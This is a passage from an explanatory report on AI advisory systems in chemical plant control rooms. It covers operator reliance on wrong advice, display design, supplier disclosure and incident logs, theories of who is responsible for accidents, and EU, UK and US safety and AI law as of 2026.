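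Whether an explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the earlier worked example, operators failed on 4% of demands with correct advice and followed half of the wrong advice. Suppose that explanations cut the 4% to 3% but raise the share of wrong advice followed to 60%. Wrong advice then leads to failure on 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10% = 64% of demands, and the overall failure rate becomes

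F = 0.03 × (1 − w) + 0.64 × w = 0.03 + 0.61w

where w is again the share of demands on which the advice is wrong. At 2% wrong advice, F falls from 5.0% to 4.2%. At 30%, it rises from 19.3% to 21.3%. Explanations would thus help a good adviser and make a poor one more dangerous, so a company cannot use them to compensate for weak test results.

Showing the system's confidence does not reliably solve the problem either. Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the adviser was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). Overall, they did no better than the others. They accepted more right advice when confidence was high, but they rejected only 64% of the wrong advice, compared with 74% when confidence was lower. In a 2006 study of icing decisions, pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice when they saw the system's confidence,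 but low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. A confidence figure probably helps most when it sharply separates good advice from bad, and a plant company can run its own tests to check whether it does.

### Asking operators to think first

One response to these findings is to make people examine the evidence before they see the advice. In their Mars-landing experiments, Srivastava and colleagues first gave some participants information about the satellites, dust storms and entry angle. These participants made better initial and final judgements than those without it, and were better at recognising when the AI was likely to be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures on 199 people, including making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. The measures reduced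 acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did.

However, participants in the 2021 study gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and operators who dislike a prompt may learn to click through it. Prompts also take time, and a long series of them could use up much of the head start that AI advice gave people in the formaldehyde trial.

Withholding the recommendation altogether may not be better. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that people studied additional information more closely without a recommendation, but that the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. For the nitrogen case, a reasonable compromise is to ask a single question that distinguishes between the two likely faults: "Is the supply pressure normal?" The system could ask it only when more than, say, two minutes remain to decide, and otherwise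 show the advice at once.

Plants can explain some of how an advisory system works before an upset occurs. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told people, before a simulated ship-navigation task, what features an imperfect aid used to form its recommendations. Participants who were told this followed the aid more and performed better. Teaching operators the same thing in a training simulator would take none of their time at the console, but trainers should include cases where the aid is wrong, since following it more helps only when its advice is good.

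Letting people choose how much information to see did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did, according to Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people used advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not help. A company can therefore choose one good display and test it, without building many options.

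### What engineers and regulators need

The engineer who approves the nitrogen adviser needs a document that states where it works and how it fails. Developers already write short "model cards" that describe a model's training, evaluation and intended use, and a plant version would add details such as these:

- **Scope:** steady production and two faults, a failed flow control and a failed nitrogen supply. The document excludes start-up.
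- **Inputs:** every sensor the software reads, and which of them also feed an alarm or a trip.
- **Known failures:** it can mistake a failed supply for a faulty valve for about ten seconds, and a stuck pressure sensor can shift the permitted range.
- **Assumptions:** the tank volume, the probability tables, the cost assigned to an explosion, and the score that the neural network learned to maximise.
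- **Performance:** the share of wrong advice for each fault, with the number of trials and the cases where the software gave no advice.

The document should be specific enough for an engineer to act on. An instruction such as "do not use this advice while the pressure sensor is under repair" can go straight into the maintenance procedure, but "accuracy may fall with poor data" is too vague to use. If the plant company replaces the tank or a sensor, the list of inputs and assumptions also shows which tests to repeat.

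A regulator needs the probability tables less than the argument built on them. For the nitrogen adviser, the company should be able to produce the hazard study, the trials behind the 2% limit on wrong advice, the results with seeded errors, and drill records showing that operators can respond with the AI switched off. It should include the failed trials and explain what it changed after each one. CISA warns that difficulty tracing AI decisions can complicate audits, which is another reason to keep the permitted range in a model that an inspector can follow.

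### What the supplier must report

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a supplier decides that users don't need to know about a function. As Skraaning and colleagues recount, Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, but left it out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' conversion training. Minutes of an earlier Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting the software as a new function might mean more certification and training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the crews struggled to counteract a system they could not see.

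The software acted by itself, so it was more dangerous than an adviser. Hidden automation can also be a good choice, as with stability control in cars, which works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. But a supplier has a similar commercial reason to describe a new AI feature as a minor update, and the plant company can't review a change it doesn't know about.

CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features, list the software components, and state where the models run. Suppliers should also disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice, along with the usual notices about security weaknesses. Requiring only an indication, rather than proof, suits a plant whose operators may act on that advice within hours.

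Suppose the supplier learns that, at another customer's plant, the adviser still identified the valve as the cause two minutes after the nitrogen supply had failed. A useful notice would list the affected versions, the conditions that trigger the error, the wrong advice and the safe response until the error is corrected. The contract could require this notice within 24 hours if an operator could act on the error, and within a month for harmless faults. Without this distinction, customers might receive so many notices that they miss the serious ones. Suppliers may worry about exposing another customer's accident, so the contract could let them describe the fault without naming the plant.

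The plant company then has to get the warning to the people at the console, because a notice in an engineer's inbox doesn't reach the night shift. The company should add a line to the advice screen, such as "Check supply pressure before following valve advice", or switch off the affected feature. CISA recommends giving the customer that control.

### The incident record

After an accident, investigators need to know what the software calculated, what the operator saw and what the operator did. CISA advises logging the AI's inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. That is a good minimum, but it leaves out the screen and the operator. For the nitrogen adviser, a fuller record would contain:

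| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Every reading the software used, with its time and any sign of a faulty sensor |
| Version | The influence diagram, neural network, cost figures and display software in use |
| Recommendation | Suspected fault, permitted range, recommended flow, confidence and alternatives |
| Withheld output | Any value that the range check hid, and any conflict without a diagnosis |
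| Display shown | A copy of the advice and explanation, and when they appeared and disappeared |
| Operator's response | Pages opened, valve switched to manual, flow entered |
| Times | One synchronised clock for the adviser, alarms and control system |

An invented record of the failed nitrogen supply shows why the details matter:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:20 | Display shows a valve fault and advises a manual flow of 5.6 |
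| 14:02:26 | Operator switches to manual and enters 5.6 |
| 14:02:30 | Diagnosis changes to a failed supply, and the display advises the backup |
| 14:02:45 | Operator starts the backup supply |

If the system saved only its final recommendation, investigators would find correct advice and an operator who had first done something else. Accurate clocks matter just as much. If the adviser's clock ran ten seconds slow, its log would put the change of diagnosis at 14:02:20. The system would then appear to have withdrawn its advice six seconds before the operator followed it by entering 5.6.

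A language-model assistant needs a longer record because the same question can produce different answers, and investigators may be unable to recreate an answer later. The system should save the question, the procedure pages it retrieved, the model's settings and the exact text shown on the screen. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should also prevent the supplier from replacing or deleting the version that gave the answer while an investigation may still need it.

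Some laws also set rules for keeping logs, but the company should check before an accident that its record is usable. After a simulator drill, it can look for gaps by asking an engineer who was not in the room to work out from the record what the operator's screen showed at a particular second.

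## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Even a complete incident record does not settle who should answer for the outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that after an accident people expect an account of what happened, and that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems. This is partly because "responsibility" has several meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

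Causal responsibility means only that something contributed to the outcome. The operator who opened the valve, the engineer who typed in the wrong tank volume and the sensor that stuck can all be causes of the same accident. Moral responsibility makes it fair to blame or praise a person. Professional responsibility comes with a role, so an engineer who approves an advisory system without reading the test results has failed in a duty even if the tank never collapses. Legal responsibility depends on statutes and contracts, and some forms require no fault.

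Inquiries go wrong when they confuse one kind of responsibility with another. The operator acts last and so is nearly always a cause, but that alone does not show that the operator is to blame.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that blame requires knowledge and control. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only if they know the facts surrounding the action, can decide freely, and can choose from suitable alternatives. Ignorance is not always an excuse, since people can be at fault for failing to find something out.

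Suppose the main nitrogen supply fails during an alarm flood, and the operator has two minutes to save the methanol tank by starting the backup. The adviser attributes the problem to the valve and recommends a manual flow of 5.6, and this time it does not correct itself. The supply pressure, which would reveal the mistake, is on another screen. At the rate of the Milford Haven flood, fifty alarms arrive in those two minutes. The operator enters 5.6 and turns to the alarms, and the tank collapses.

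The operator did not know that the supply had failed. The reading was available on a page that takes only seconds to open, but the operator first had to realise that this page mattered. A fair judgement of the operator depends on whether a competent colleague with the same training, screens and two minutes would have looked, and a simulator trial can test this. If most of the plant's operators follow the same error when it is seeded in a trial under the same load, the company has little basis for blaming the one who followed it on the night.

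The operator also had little control. Without time for a diagnosis, the only alternative to following the advice was guessing. So the operator deserves little blame. The operator would deserve more if the screen had shown a warning to check the supply pressure first, or if the operator had skipped the training session that taught this check.

In the second case, the valve control has failed and the adviser correctly recommends 5.6. The operator suspects the supply, rejects the advice and goes to check, and the tank collapses in the meantime. This operator had more control than the first because they formed a judgement and acted on it despite a visible alternative. The knowledge condition concerns what the operator could know at the time, and nobody at the console knew then that the advice was right, although many people would call the operator plainly blameworthy.

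Whether the rejection was reasonable depends on the odds and the stakes. If following wrong advice does R times as much harm as rejecting right advice, rejecting is the better choice whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds

1 / (R + 1)

With the earlier ratio of 50, the threshold is about 2%, and an operator who saw the adviser make this mistake last month could reasonably put the chance that the advice is wrong higher than that. But here the operator had no time to fall back on the alarms and procedures, so rejecting right advice was about as harmful as following wrong advice. R was therefore close to 1, and the operator needed to think the advice more likely wrong than right before rejecting it. Nobody can work this out during an upset, so the company has to turn it into a rule beforehand, such as which single reading to check and when to stop checking. An operator who rejects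 the advice out of dislike for the machine, without looking at any reading, is at fault even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

If the company excuses operators who follow wrong advice but disciplines those who override right advice, operators will learn to follow all advice. The plant could then tolerate fewer errors in the advice, because operators would no longer catch them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

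If the first operator has a good excuse, somebody else may be to blame, but Matthias argues that with learning machines it can be nobody. The user of an ordinary machine answers for the consequences while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. The manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour.

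Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The person on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. No one had enough control to be justly blamed, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

An advisory system seems to avoid the problem because a person approves each action. In a footnote, Matthias considers this remedy for software that diagnoses lung cancer and rejects it, because the software is meant for places that have no expert and nobody would need it if an expert could check every result. A control room does have an expert, but in the first case the expert has no time to check. That case therefore fits well with Matthias's wider claim that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works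 too fast. The claim hardly applies to the second case, where the operator did exercise judgement.

The claim about manufacturers is less convincing for a plant, because it is strongest for software that keeps learning while in use, and a plant company can insist on a frozen version that engineers have tested. The supplier may not know which recommendations will be wrong, but it can know that about 2% will be. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it does not rule out errors, yet process safety depends on it. If a company relies on an automatic shutdown that it knows will fail once in a hundred demands, it answers for that choice, even though nobody can predict when the failure will happen. Matthias comes close to conceding this in another footnote, which allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

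Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If investigators can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be held responsible, and there is still no gap.

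The first half of the dilemma is enough for both control-room cases, because responsibility can be traced to the people who tested, installed and approved the adviser, and in the second case perhaps to the operator. The second half would be little comfort to the plant's neighbours. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow and how much people's strong intuitions call for, and points out that a gap can leave victims struggling to get compensation, an apology or even an explanation. Tigard may be right that nobody deserves blame in such a case, but the neighbours would still need those things from someone.

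*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, and that if this were enough to abolish responsibility, responsibility among humans would make no sense either. It adds that holding people responsible is still justified because it helps to make them more responsible. This explains why blaming the software achieves so little. According to *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, blame makes sense only if its target can understand what is being demanded of them and respond to it. A supplier's test manager can do that by testing failed supplies properly next time. So can an operator who rejected the advice without looking. An operator who had no real chance of catching the error has nothing to correct, and blame may only teach them to hide the next mistake.

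### Many hands, and the nearest pair

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among public officials, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The people involved ranged from several programmers to company executives.

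The collapsed tank in the first case could have a similar history. A tester at the supplier saw the wrong valve diagnosis and logged it as minor. The integrator, the firm that connected the adviser to the plant's controls, put the supply pressure on another screen because there wasn't enough space. A process engineer approved the system based on its average accuracy, and the site manager had reduced the night shift to one operator. Each could truthfully say that their decision alone would have done no harm. Matthias worries about cases where nobody had enough control, but here several people each had some.

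When so many people share responsibility, the one who acted last is the easiest to blame. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in a complex automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room operators had no direct indication of the water level in part of the system and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without human failures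 the accident would have been a minor incident.

The other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to a stall they could have corrected. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A supplier's contract can shift blame to a plant's operator in the same way. If it states that all output is advisory and that the operator remains responsible for every action, wrong advice counts as normal operation, and any accident that follows it is operator error by definition. A plant company should refuse that clause, or at least add the supplier's duties to the contract.

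Both control-room operators are likely to become crumple zones, the second more so because "operator ignored AI warning" makes a simple headline. But the concept cannot show that an operator is blameless. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Someone has to establish how much a person knew and controlled before calling the blame misplaced. The evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

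In Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, the press blamed the computer, partly because the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The reverse happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been disabled. A plant company can learn from these cases by waiting to name a cause publicly until investigators have compared the adviser's log with what the operator saw.

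### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify in advance what would keep people responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may have only enough information to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

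A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test whether it responds to the facts with a criterion from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which requires that the output would be different if the facts were different. They mention software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The adviser fails the same test if it would still blame the valve when the valve was sound and the supply had failed. In the first case, it blames the valve right up to the collapse.

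Someone must separately decide whose reasons the system should track. If the cost an advisory system assigns to an explosion leaves out deaths, the system tracks the plant company's financial reasons and ignores those of the field operators and neighbours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to chains of people. Pilots who fly with an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let them do their duty,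 and designers must not make this check unduly difficult. A pilot who neglects the check may be responsible for a later collision, even if the pilot could do nothing by then to prevent it. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers, inspectors or mechanics on whom the pilot relied.

The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. The paper describes programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so there is a gap in responsibility. The same can easily happen in a plant. The supplier's engineers know about the wrong valve diagnosis but regard operations as the customer's concern, while the site manager accepts responsibility but believes the 98% figure in the brochure.

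In the first case, the system fails the tracking condition, and responsibility traces back to whoever allowed it to advise during alarm floods, if they understood its limits. In the second case, the system tracked the fault correctly. The operator answers for rejecting the advice if the display offered usable evidence that the advice was right. Otherwise, the people who designed the display do.

This is the most useful of the four positions for a plant because it applies before anything has gone wrong. Its weakness is the phrase "at least one", because a company could nominally meet the condition by training a single process engineer to understand the adviser perfectly, even if that engineer had no power to switch it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people in the chain must be capable of preventing harm, but they don't specify what that requires.

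### How people assign blame

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame humans or machines more. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, participants judged a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human did, and assigned more blame to the automation and its designers.

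In a third experiment, participants judged decisions about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for either choice. The researchers suggested that people are less inclined to see AI as part of a social structure such as a chain of command. If so, people may judge an operator who departs from the expected action more strictly than software that does the same, which would count against an operator who overrides advice.

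Gall and Stanton's own experiment comes closer to an advisory system. Its 31 participants guided aircraft to safety in a simple air-traffic game of 24 short trials. An artificial teammate recommended routes, with false positive and false negative rates of 10% each, and participants could accept, reject or ignore its recommendations. The teammate's picture was either human-like or machine-like, with stars marking it as a subordinate, an equal or a superior. After each trial, participants divided the blame. They trusted human-like and low-ranking teammates more, and accepted more of the blame for failures themselves.

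The sample was small, the participants came from a Facebook advertisement, and the task had no real stakes. Still, the teammates' error rates were the same throughout, so a picture and a badge were enough to change who took the blame. A plant company should be wary of giving an adviser a face and the title of "assistant", because this might make operators more willing to follow the advice and more likely to blame themselves when it fails.

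In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US supplier of lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the survey on its own website, and Tilo (2026) reported it in November in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, an article in a magazine for human resources managers. Tilo mentions no other sponsor, so TRADESAFE presumably paid for the survey, and it benefits when employers worry about safety.

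Each respondent read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. At random, they learned that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had. These shares blamed the company's leaders or its safety department:

| Origin of the procedure | Blamed leaders or safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
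| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

In the unreviewed version, where the mistake led to a serious injury, only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. If the three groups were equal in size, at about 170 people each, chance could easily explain the difference between the first two rows but probably not the 17-point difference between the first and last. Adding a review thus moved blame away from the organisation. The article does not report who was blamed instead, but the reviewer is an obvious candidate. If so, a company could protect its leaders by adding a reviewer's signature, even if the reviewer had no time to read the document.

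These results do not refute Elish's argument. The respondents were workers judging an invented case about a document, while her examples concern press coverage of real accidents in which someone had just made a mistake at the controls. The respondents may also have sympathised with a fellow worker.

In the survey, only 18% of workers said that their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Safety professionals are the most likely to do these reviews but were the least likely to report them, so some leaders are probably relying on checks that nobody carries out.

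Regulators have begun to fault companies for not checking what AI writes. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. According to SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?*, the agency objected that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance.

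### Assigning duties before an accident

A plant company can use all this to assign duties before it switches the adviser on. It starts with a foreseeable failure from the hazard study and lists the duties that would prevent it or limit the damage, each with one named holder. For each holder it then asks four questions:

- **Information:** will this person know, or be able to find out, that action is needed?
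- **Authority:** can they act without waiting for permission?
- **Time:** can they finish before the harm occurs?
- **Resources:** do they have the staff, tools, training and money?

If any answer is no, the company provides what is missing or gives the duty to someone who has all four. Information and time correspond roughly to the knowledge and control that blame requires. Authority and resources address what the tracing condition does not specify.

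For the wrong valve diagnosis during an alarm flood, a first draft might look like this:

| Holder | Duty in the first draft | Information | Authority | Time | Resources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Correct the error and warn customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Integrator | Show the supply pressure beside the advice | No: has no list of known errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | The supplier hands over the list |
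| Site manager | Decide whether advice may appear during alarm floods | No: has seen only average accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | The process engineer reports results for each fault, under heavy load |
| Process engineer | Switch off valve advice after a warning | Yes | No: needs the manager's approval | Yes | No: nobody covers nights | The engineer gets standing authority, and so does the shift supervisor at night |
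| Operator | Notice that the diagnosis is wrong | No: the reading is on another screen | Yes | No: two minutes, fifty alarms | No: alone at the console | The duty moves to the supplier, whose software must check the supply pressure before it blames the valve |

Many companies would have left the duty with the operator, who fails three of the four tests. Every change creates a new duty, which has to pass the same tests. The supplier's software can check the supply pressure only if it receives that reading. If it does not, the integrator has to connect the sensor, and if the plant has no such sensor, the site manager has to buy one or forbid valve advice. The operator can keep a smaller duty, such as starting the backup when a tone signals that the flow has not risen. The company should test in the simulator whether operators can manage even that during a flood.

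Other failures lead to different holders:

| Failure | Duty | Holder | What the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck pressure sensor shifts the recommended range | Suspend the advice until the sensor is working | Process engineer | An alert when two sensors disagree, and authority to suspend |
| An update changes the advice | Refuse the update until engineers have repeated the tests | Site manager | Notice from the supplier, and staff to run the tests |
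| The advice names the wrong tank | Check every sensor label before start-up | Integrator | Current drawings and access to the plant |
| The advice appears too late to work | Remove it once the last time to decide has passed | Supplier | Response times measured at the plant |
| The operator rejects right advice | Make the agreed check, then follow the written procedure | Operator | A procedure that works without the AI, and regular drills |

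The last row sets a fair standard for the operator in the second case. An operator who made the agreed check and followed the procedure has done their duty, even if the advice turns out to be right.

The procedure has a loophole, because a supplier that never tests for a failed nitrogen supply can claim that it lacked the information to prevent the error. The first question therefore includes what the holder could find out, and the holder has a separate duty to find it out, just as a pilot has a duty to check the aircraft before a flight. The company should also ask the holders the four questions, because the survey suggests that a site manager may sincerely believe that an engineer reviews every update while the engineer knows there is no time to do so. Holders need to be able to refuse a duty they cannot carry out, because otherwise the table will only record whom the company intends to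 blame.

Going through every failure this way would take too long, so a company could begin with those the hazard study ranks as most serious. Some failures will be missing from the table because nobody foresaw them. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a failure, perhaps no individual deserves blame for it, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. The company still has to answer for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. A company that installs an adviser knows that the adviser will sometimes fail in ways no one predicted, so it owes the people harmed an explanation and repair, even if every person in the table did their duty.

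## What the law requires of plant companies and suppliers

The law usually holds the plant company responsible first. Safety law makes the company responsible for preventing major accidents, whatever tools its staff use, and it cannot transfer that duty to a supplier by contract. European lawmakers have recently added duties for AI suppliers, but most of these had not taken effect by December 2026.

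European and British major-hazard law calls the plant company the "operator". The EU's AI Act calls it the "deployer" and the supplier the "provider".

### Major-hazard law

The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012) applies to sites that hold more than a listed quantity of dangerous substances. For methanol the threshold is 500 tonnes, and stricter duties begin at 5,000 tonnes. Under Article 5, the company must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the authorities at any time that it has done so. If an inspector asks about an advisory system, the company therefore has to show that it controls the risk, even if the inspector has not shown that the advice is bad. The company's safety case and trial results are the obvious proof.

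The directive also requires a safety management system that covers training, alarm management and management of change, and an adviser affects all three. The larger sites must submit a safety report and review it before any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. There is no special test for software. But an adviser can halve or double the operator's failures, so a company that considers it insignificant should record its reasons.

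In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) impose nearly the same duties. HSE and the environmental regulators jointly enforce them at most sites, and must stop an operation if its safety measures are seriously deficient. As in the earlier cost comparison, these duties could in principle require a company to buy an AI adviser, but the evidence from simulators is still far too weak to justify such a requirement.

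The US process safety management rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992, is more prescriptive. It covers processes involving at least 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) of formaldehyde. Companies must analyse the hazards of each process, including human factors, and revalidate the analysis every five years. They must also keep written procedures that give the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them and the steps to correct a deviation, and certify every year that these are current. If an AI adviser recommends steps that the procedure doesn't contain, an inspector can ask which the operators should follow.

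The same rule requires a formal review before changes to technology, equipment or procedures, and it would be hard to argue that a new model version that alters the advice is not such a change. However, the rule exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric storage tanks, so at a formaldehyde plant it might cover the reactor but not the methanol tank.

### When the AI Act treats an adviser as high-risk

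The AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A plant adviser can be high-risk only if it is a safety component, a term that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users or optimises performance, in ways unrelated to safety, qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

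According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system's intended purpose is the one its supplier states in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. An advisory system could therefore count as a safety component if its supplier promises fewer accidents in a brochure.

How dangerous a failure is depends on the plant. The Commission counts both wrong and late outputs as failures. One of its examples is energy-saving software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance and could cause an explosion if it malfunctioned. The more often operators follow wrong advice, the weaker the argument a supplier might make that advice endangers nobody until a person acts on it. A company's trial with deliberately seeded errors could therefore become legal evidence.

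### Why the Act lists electricity but not chemicals

A safety component is high-risk only if it also falls within one of the areas that the Act lists or is part of certain regulated products. The listed areas include the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, explains that failures there could endanger lives and appreciably disrupt social and economic activity. The Act gives no reason for leaving out chemical production. Legislators may have left it out because shutting down a chemical works does not cut off a city's water or electricity, although an accident there can kill as many people as one at a power station. They may also have regarded Seveso III as sufficient.

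Even a power station's AI advisory system may fall outside the high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that the rules apply only if the company using the system is a designated "critical entity". National governments had to designate these companies by 17 July 2026. A company does not have to tell its supplier that it has been designated, and can instead require a system that meets the high-risk rules.

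This category has odd boundaries. The European Union's list of essential services includes oil refining, so a refinery can be a critical entity, but the AI Act's list of areas does not mention oil. The EU directive on critical entities can cover the parts of a nuclear power station that transmit electricity, but it excludes the specifically nuclear parts. An AI adviser for the switchyard could therefore be high-risk under the AI Act while one for the reactor is not.

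The Commission's draft examples for electricity are hard to reconcile with one another:

| Draft example | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them | No |
| Warns the grid control centre of a coming outage, and the operator decides what to do | No |

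In all three examples a person makes the decision, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The classification seems to depend on how closely the output is tied to a critical function. An advisory system that recommends whether to shut down a generating unit resembles the first example, and one that reports unusual vibration in a pump resembles the other two.

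The examples also date from May, before the July amendment. The Commission excluded the outage warning partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. Under the amended Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, and this rule applies throughout the Act. A missed warning or a wrong recommendation might therefore count as such a failure, even though the draft examples suggest otherwise. The guidelines will not settle the question. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

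### How product-safety law may bring in a chemical plant

An AI advisory system in a chemical plant could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The relevant laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, and they must also require an outside body to assess the product's conformity. If the manufacturer is allowed to rely on harmonised standards instead, that does not by itself remove the system from the high-risk class.

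In both of the European Commission's examples for such plants, the software takes action. One system monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and the other predicts a runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. Advisory software could still qualify if its failure would create a danger, but it has to be part of the product. If the maker of a reactor vessel sells it with advisory software for overpressure, the software may well be covered. If the plant company buys an advisory system for the whole control room, that system probably isn't covered, because a chemical plant is not itself a product under these laws. The Pressure Equipment Directive excludes industrial installations that a user assembles on its own site. It also applies only above 0.5 bar over atmospheric pressure, which many storage tanks never reach.

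The July amendment removed software for machinery, such as an adviser built into a compressor, from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include those on human oversight in design, record-keeping and incident reports, but not the article on deployers' duties. The new requirements may therefore fall almost entirely on the manufacturer rather than the plant company.

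### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document its design and build in automatic logs. Article 14 of the Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

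Article 26 sets out the plant company's duties. The company must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Before using the system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a major accident inquiry.

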